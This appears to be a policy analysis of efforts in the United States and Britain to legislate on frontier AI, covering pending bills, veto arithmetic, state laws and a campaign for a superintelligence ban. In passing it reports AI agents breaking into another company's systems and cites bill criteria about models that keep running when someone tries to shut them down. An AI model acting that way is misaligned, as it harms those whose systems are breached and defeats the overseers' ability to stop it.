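| Warning | What followed within a year | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, Security Council, July 2023 | A UN advisory body and a non-binding General Assembly resolution | New body |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 | Law |
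| Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration, October–November 2023 | Britain's AI Safety Institute; safety pledges by 16 companies in Seoul | Institute and voluntary pledges |
| Harris, November 2023 | An American AI Safety Institute; one more company joined earlier pledges | Institute and voluntary pledge |
| Vance's interview, May 2025 | An order against state AI laws, and no federal safety law | Nothing binding on developers |

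The single law, the EU's AI Act, is weak evidence that speeches lead to legislation, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, more than two years before von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. The American institute did produce guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models, listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), but developers were free to ignore them.

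Two days before Harris spoke, Biden also signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. This requirement was binding and came faster than any statute could have, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

A year is a short time to judge by, since major laws often take longer, and five cases chosen for their prominence can't establish a rule. Still, most of the results were things a government can do without a legislature. With an institute or a pledge, a leader can respond within weeks and lose few votes. Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules in Britain needed an Act of Parliament and is still unfulfilled. The warnings of autumn 2026 have so far led to the same kinds of result, an accord and a task force, though the year after them has barely begun.

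### Whether talk prepares the way for limits or replaces them

Supporters of strict limits still have reason to welcome such statements. A lawmaker who proposes a ban is less likely to sound like a crank once a prime minister has described the same danger at the Royal Society. Officials also reuse earlier wording. "Human control" appeared in the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and again, applied to all AI, in China's account of Shenzhen. A negotiator who wanted a treaty could start from words both presidents have already accepted.

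The opposing view is that officials express concern and set up bodies to address it instead of imposing limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. An opponent of a safety bill can now say that the companies already have auditors and the government already has a task force. The executive branch's renaming of AI may hurt strict proposals more directly, because under the new vocabulary Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a ban on ordinary AI tools such as spam filters.

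The American record since September fits the second view better, because the administration has set up several bodies but supported no binding duty on developers. Audits are the exception. Once companies have hired auditors and built the teams, a law requiring audits costs them little and mainly burdens rivals that never signed. The accord could therefore make mandatory audits easier to pass, but not a pause or a ban.

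## What a bill needs to become law in the United States

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January 2027 they will control which bills come to a vote, but they can't make law alone. A bill to restrict frontier AI will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate and then President Trump's signature. If he vetoes it, an override would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

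Every bill now before Congress lapses when the session ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The current versions still show how much the proposals differ.

### The main federal proposals

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main limit | Heaviest penalty | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Voluntary standards for controlling AI agents | None | House, September 2026 |
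| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports, temporary emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day; prison | House, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working off switch, and shutdown orders after an incident | $20 million a day | House, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Government testing before release | At least $1 million a day | Senate, September 2025 |
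| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution | Both chambers, September 2026 |

The mildest of these, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines that Common Dreams describes as voluntary. *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, suggests that agent security may be the easiest AI subject for a divided Congress because it uses familiar cybersecurity ideas such as inventories and access controls.

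#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over that idea, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call.

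The sponsors narrowed the override when they split that draft into separate bills. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post that welcomed the result, the revision took seven weeks. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the first sponsors. On 23 July the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It has 11 co-sponsors but has not reached the floor.

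The duties rise with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; pay for a yearly independent audit |
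| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Undergo continuous assessment by a verifier that the government licenses |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that raised billions but sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence would therefore avoid the audit. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects small firms as computing gets cheaper. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

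The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For a superintelligence, the answer would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. American regulators have valued a life at about $13 million in cost-benefit studies. At that value, a 1% chance of killing 340 million Americans is a loss of about $44 trillion (0.01 × 340 million × $13 million), more than the US economy produces in a year. A verifier who put the chance at one in a million would count a loss of only $4.4 billion, and almost any successful product would pass.

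Only the emergency orders could stop development. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's training, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a final one. Each renewal would require a new finding, and the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists a penalty of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations.

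The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, such as the breach of Hugging Face, but that breach probably did too little damage to justify an order. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. To repeat June's export order against Anthropic, they would have to give a different reason.

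Trahan has since moved towards stricter rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

#### Off switches and tests before release

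The AI Kill Switch Act, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, would require developers to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary the only official who could act against an imminent catastrophe. Congress would have to decide which department was in charge before it could pass both bills. The FRONTIER Act would also allow an order before any harm occurred, while orders under the Kill Switch Act would follow an incident.

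A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would bar developers that refuse to take part from releasing their models. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists co-sponsors from two states, Connecticut and Tennessee. Only one of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, had signed on.

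#### The ban on superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though it is also called the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Reports give different dates for it because Sanders's office announced it as "forthcoming" on 3 September, and the two sponsors introduced it on 23 September.

The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill and the later announcement. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which might have outlawed products already on sale. The announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy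 or disempower humanity.

Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria, including a model's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured computer systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these were enough, some current models would probably qualify, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. But the law firm may have merged two categories, because Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a ban on superintelligence and separate restrictions on systems that show dangerous capabilities associated with it.

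A definition based on capabilities, unlike one based on computing power, doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In practice, the limits would therefore depend mostly on the pause and the approval system, which apply before anyone knows whether a model meets the definition.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to develop or release advanced models, and the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

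*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an AP story, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, even though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. In a poll by a progressive firm, 68% of likely voters supported it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is a co-sponsor, and the best-known supporters are all Democrats or, like Sanders, caucus with them. The bill was still in committee in early November.

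Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place. In March, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress would first have to agree on the halt, but after that gridlock would help its supporters, because the halt would continue until Congress agreed on the protective law.

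### Whose votes decide

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why a new majority often changes so little law. His model places legislators along a line, which for AI would run from those who want the weakest rules to those who want the strictest. Each votes for a bill if it is closer to what she wants than current policy is. Most senators' votes are predictable, and the outcome depends on the legislators Krehbiel calls pivots: the senator who would supply the 60th vote and, if the president objects, the members who would complete a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

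According to Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three House seats unassigned. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists only 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats for the Democrats because it relies on an earlier, incomplete count.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
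|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | 60 senators | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 representatives | 259–262 | 28–31 | 16–18% |

These figures assume that everyone votes and no Democrat defects. The Senate is the harder half of an override, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to defy the president. In the House, only seven Republicans were founding members of the AI safety caucus, a quarter of the number needed even if each of them would vote against Trump. Congress overrode just one of the ten vetoes in his first term. (That one was on the annual defence act, which had passed with large majorities in both parties.)

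#### How strict a law could be

An invented scale shows how the pivots limit what Congress can pass. Suppose that 0 means no rules, 100 means a complete ban, and current policy is at 10. A senator who wants 30 would accept anything up to 50, because 50 is as far above 30 as current policy is below it. In general, someone who wants stricter rules than exist now will accept a bill up to

2 × (what she wants) − (current policy)

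Suppose the 60th senator wants 30, the 67th wants 22 and the president wants 15, and the highest values they would accept are 50, 34 and 20. A bill at 20 could pass with the president's signature. A bill above 20 but no higher than 34 would need a veto override, which could succeed if the pivotal House member agreed with the 67th senator. Nothing above 34 could become law, even if the average Democrat wanted 60.

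On the same scale, a complete ban could get past a filibuster only if the 60th senator wanted at least 55, halfway between current policy and a ban. Either the president or the override pivots would also have to want at least 55. Mild rules can therefore pass in a Congress where a ban has no chance. A frightened president would also make a large difference. If Trump's preference rose from 15 to 25, he would sign anything up to 40.

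Krehbiel's model has the awkward implication that a mild safety law should already have passed if the pivots and the president all wanted slightly more than nothing. The model leaves out the Speaker and committee chairs, who can keep a bill that would win from reaching a vote. The election removed that obstacle for bills that Democrats like. The model also puts all AI policy on a single scale, but Republicans may want a federal law mainly because it would override state laws, and Democrats may oppose it for the same reason. Bargaining over whether to override state laws could help a bill pass or cause it to fail.

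Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation with a simple majority of senators, but this would gain them little on AI while Trump can veto bills.

### Ways around the filibuster and the veto

A president can veto a standalone bill on AI audits much more easily than a defence budget that includes a page on them, so lawmakers try to attach controversial measures to bills that have to pass. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, AI bills without veto-proof majorities will probably need either bipartisan support or to be attached to a must-pass bill.

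The annual defence act is lawmakers' favourite route for passing AI measures. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the act for 2027, with support from both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from renting access to them. Export limits could slow a rival's work on superintelligence, but they would not impose safety requirements on American developers. Opponents of regulation have tried the same route. In 2025 they sought to add an override of state AI laws to the defence act, but Congress left it out after resistance from both parties.

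Congress also has to pass spending bills, and the current funding expires on 11 December. It could use these bills to pay for more technical staff at NIST, or to bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Spending conditions are a poor way to regulate private companies, though, and Congress usually has to renew them every year.

Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental, so a data-centre tax might qualify, but a requirement to test models almost certainly wouldn't. Trump could veto a bill containing either measure.

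Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to the National Law Review. The companies can decline that request now, but after January the same Democrats could subpoena the records. Enforcing a subpoena can take months in court, and criminal contempt cases depend on Trump's Justice Department.

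A committee cannot order a company to stop training a model. It can investigate, and other people can also act on what it finds. Jones Walker lists state attorneys general, plaintiffs and customers among those who might ask for the same documents.

Senate Democrats will also control confirmations, including those to the Federal Trade Commission. But they would have no say over the official who administered the FRONTIER Act, because the bill has the Commerce Secretary appoint the new under secretary for AI security and doesn't mention the Senate.

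### Disagreements among Democrats

The four Republican votes can help pass a bill only if Democrats agree on one. The National Law Review says Democrats differ on licensing, liability and taxation, with proposals ranging from NIST standards to bank-style federal charters for AI companies. The approaches differ in who decides whether a model is safe enough. Licensing gives that decision to a regulator before release, standards have an auditor check that the company followed written rules, and liability leaves the decision to a court after someone has been hurt.

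Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours enforceable NIST standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a similar bill about AI agents. Liability could work alongside standards, and it does not require Congress to specify tests. But it is badly suited to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and a company that expects any large disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to care about damages beyond its own worth.

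Sanders and Casar want the ban to be a top priority for the new majority, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Most of their party's committee leaders are working on milder measures. A vote on the ban could still help an audit bill by making it look moderate, or hurt it by letting opponents describe every safety bill as a step towards a ban.

The leading bills variously give power to Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy or a new department. The committee that oversees an agency usually expects to write the law that agency will enforce, so choosing an agency also means choosing a committee. Some incoming leaders are already resisting a select committee on AI for that reason. Combining the bills would mean persuading several chairs to give up control of the subject just as it has become prominent.

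The 2028 presidential election gives Democrats a reason to hold out. AP reports that possible candidates have rushed to publish AI plans. A senator running on strict rules may prefer leaving the issue unresolved to letting Trump sign a weak bill and take credit for it.

### Light rules or a deal in 2027

*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that divided government favours light regulation. Many new members want strict rules, but any law has to survive the veto of an administration that doesn't. Londono concludes that only bills that deal with the main worries without holding back innovation have a chance of becoming law.

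Krehbiel's model with a reluctant president follows the same reasoning. It implies that in 2027 either Trump will sign a bill close to the original FRONTIER Act or weaker, probably with some override of state law, or nothing will pass. The argument depends on Democrats preferring a weak law to none. But California, New York and Illinois already have transparency rules, so Democrats would gain little from a federal law that merely replaced them.

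The other argument is that Republicans could accept regulation because they fear losing elections. The National Law Review, writing about an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, suggests that a poor election result could make Republicans and the administration reconsider their resistance. The result was poor, and Trump has since softened his language on regulation. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have also been working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If this view is right, we would expect Republicans to co-sponsor Trahan's stricter version in the spring, and Trump to stop threatening state laws before he gets anything in return.

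Republicans who fear losing their seats may still not make a deal. Those who lost in November can't vote in 2027, and most of those who survived represent safer seats, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is more dangerous than a Democrat. A worried Republican could also offer voters a bill on electricity prices instead. Obernolte's reluctance to accept Trahan's changes is some evidence against a deal, though he may be bargaining.

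On present evidence, a narrow law on chips or agent security looks more likely in 2027 than a general safety law, and audits and incident reports look more likely than licensing. A pause or ban would require the president or many Republicans to change their minds. WilmerHale notes that a major AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation and widen the range of measures lawmakers would accept. The summer's breaches led to several bills but no law, so an attack would presumably have to be worse than those to get one passed.

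### The state laws

States have already passed AI safety laws, though Congress has not. California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report how they followed it for each new model. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

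New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill weakened, its penalties went up to $30 million and it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Illinois has similar requirements on transparency and incidents. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's requirements and the others.

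None of these laws lets a state stop a company from training or releasing a model. A developer could comply by publishing a framework that accepted large risks and following it exactly. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. The fines are also small. For a company at California's $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day could reach $365 million over a year, or about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large.

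The state laws still matter because they give governments information they would otherwise lack, and because a developer that publishes a promise can get into trouble for breaking it. They also affect developers elsewhere, since few companies would give up customers in California. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so other states may copy or extend these laws.

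#### The fight over preemption

Technology companies have asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* gives the usual argument that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Complying with fifty different sets of rules could waste money that a developer might have spent on safety. So far, though, the three state laws on frontier safety are so alike that they hardly form a patchwork. A stronger argument for preemption is that states might later impose tests that contradict each other.

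In 2025, Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That vote overstates the opposition, because senators who had backed the moratorium voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But it failed even though Republicans controlled Congress, and it included no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have blocked.

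In December 2025, Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's act stays in force unless a judge or Congress overrides it. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state AI rules but let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

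Preemption can weaken enforcement even where states keep a role. Under the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, state attorneys general could have sued companies, but the federal government could have frozen and taken over any such suit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Under that wording, a state law against building superintelligence might survive because it falls outside all three areas, though a court could disagree.

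Polls show more opposition to preemption of state AI laws than support for it. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports two of them. In a November 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% opposed using the defence act to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%. In a May 2025 Echelon Insights poll, nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state regulation.

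Public Citizen campaigns against the industry, and both polls had sponsors concerned with families and children, so this selection of polls isn't neutral. The YouGov question also combined preemption with military spending, which some people may dislike regardless of preemption. About a quarter of respondents took no side, as did about a third of Trump voters. Neither question included the bargain Congress would be discussing, which is strong federal rules in return for weaker state powers.

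Legislators may give more weight to opposition from state officials. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit preemption and to let states enforce any federal AI rules, WilmerHale reports. Cantwell also opposes overriding state laws. Democrats can therefore refuse preemption with little political risk, but preemption is the concession Republicans want most, and the 60th vote in the Senate will probably be a Republican's.

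## Parliaments in Britain and Canada, and law in the European Union

British polls on AI resemble American ones, and a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass laws without 60 votes in a Senate or a president's signature. Yet by early December 2026 Britain had no law on frontier AI. The European Union, which has to get laws past both a parliament and the governments of 27 countries, has had one since 2024.

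### British opinion and Labour's pledge

In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. According to Time, 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60% would ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI favoured both laws, and respondents did not have to choose between them or accept any trade-off. As in the United States, support for the ban would probably have been much lower if they had been forced to choose.

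The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies with less of a stake in the answers, surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. They found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The word "product" may have made people think of something like a faulty medical app, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of their views on superintelligence.

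Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" when it was delivered in July 2024. Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that neither a bill nor a consultation had appeared.

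### How ControlAI recruited lawmakers

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. According to its own account (Andrea, 2026), it wrote to every lawmaker, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to support the campaign publicly. Staff spoke openly about human extinction. Many of the politicians had never heard of the danger before the meeting.

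A study on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by a user called lgonza, gives the fullest figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, after more than 160 meetings held by about three full-time staff. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which cannot vote on Westminster bills.

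Roughly 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing. At that rate, 160 meetings with one such politician each would have produced about 78 signatures, so perhaps 45 people signed without being persuaded at a meeting, some of them by email. The study estimates that constituents' messages account for only five to ten signatures.

The total seems to have grown little over the summer. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put it at "more than 125" on 30 July.

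#### What a signature commits a member to

The four-sentence text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

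A signatory therefore accepts that superintelligence threatens security, but only reports what others think about extinction. She doesn't promise to vote for any bill, and the statement doesn't mention a ban. A Labour MP who endorses the statement's last sentence goes no further than the party's manifesto. ControlAI wants much more. Its founder, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing development would do nothing about the danger.

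ControlAI's mild statement may still have prepared people for a stronger one. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Stan names five of them besides the bill's sponsor, and four of those five had already signed ControlAI's statement: John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

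#### How the campaign compares with others

The forum study set ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns, which the authors chose for their variety of methods, size and subject. It compared how fast each signed people up, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. The authors concluded that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. Three of the comparisons are close enough to check by dividing signatures by years:

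| Campaign | Signatures | Period | All signatures per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

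ControlAI gained supporters twice as fast as Zero Hour overall but no faster among MPs, whose votes matter most to a bill. The Big Ask was faster on both measures, although its supporters only had to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that takes an MP almost no effort. If the people who are easiest to persuade sign first, averages over several years also favour a newer campaign. But ControlAI started with a subject most politicians had never considered, whereas climate change and Europe were already familiar.

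Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the study, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They disclose both facts. A more basic limit is that the study counts signatures, while the Big Ask campaign ended in the Climate Change Act 2008. The government announced that bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI's campaign has run longer than that without a government bill.

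### What Parliament did with the issue

The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk by the end of January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the one on 29 January, on an international moratorium. In his speech in that debate, *Superintelligent AI*, the Liberal Democrat Clement-Jones (2026) complained that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could only advise. He cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that countries can agree quickly, but wrongly said that every country had signed it within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009, though the treaty began limiting production of ozone-depleting chemicals long before then.

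#### The emergency shutdown amendment

On 18 March, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

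The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC story, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that a spokesman said companies were responsible for developing their products safely.

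The objection is sound for a rogue system running on American servers but much weaker for one in a British data centre, which the amendment also covered. A country may want to protect its own hospitals and power stations even if it can't protect anyone else's.

#### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

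This definition is based on what a system could do to a government, so it would include a narrow hacking system that could disable one but exclude a highly intelligent system that couldn't. As with the American bill from Sanders and Casar, officials would have to recognize such a system before it exists, so prevention would depend mostly on the controls on precursors.

The government said the bill was not the right approach, which probably ended its chances of passing. Parliament sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, which ordinary members introduce. Bills introduced the way Sobel's was come after those drawn in a ballot, and once time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Six days later, Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to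 lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs apparently did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th.

### What ministers have offered since September

The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber security bill against loss of control of AI, for example through reports of near misses. The bill had by then reached the House of Lords. Narayan also promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

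Committees of MPs and peers wanted more AI legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed measures missing from British law, including a legal right of access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop. One of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, had signed ControlAI's statement. On 20 November, the government answered the human rights committee by emphasizing the role of existing regulators.

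Burnham then changed his tone but hardly changed his policy. He told senior MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" and that recursive self-improvement had come much closer. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He announced one amendment to the cyber security bill, which would only commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

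Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before a national AI law, which has no timetable. The G20 compact is due at a summit in November 2027. A bill that waited for it would probably reach Parliament in 2028, with a general election due by August 2029. G20 agreements need consensus, so President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed international guardrails, could effectively veto the compact.

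### Why a government with a majority did not act

A prime minister with a secure majority can pass almost any law. The king's assent is a formality, the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year, and by convention it doesn't block a manifesto promise at second reading. In Krehbiel's model, the pivotal lawmaker is close to the middle of the governing party, and there is no equivalent of the 60th senator whose vote is needed to end a filibuster in the US Senate.

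But the same system gives the government control of the timetable. A British cabinet that dislikes a bill can decline to introduce it, while an American president has to veto it in public. Labour's pledge of binding rules lapsed without a vote, so voters and campaigners had no record to hold against anyone.

Delay was attractive partly because ministers see AI as a source of growth and want the companies to invest in Britain. The forum study counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI mostly targeted ordinary members. Even so, within the department then in charge of AI, industry outnumbered other groups by nearly nine to one.

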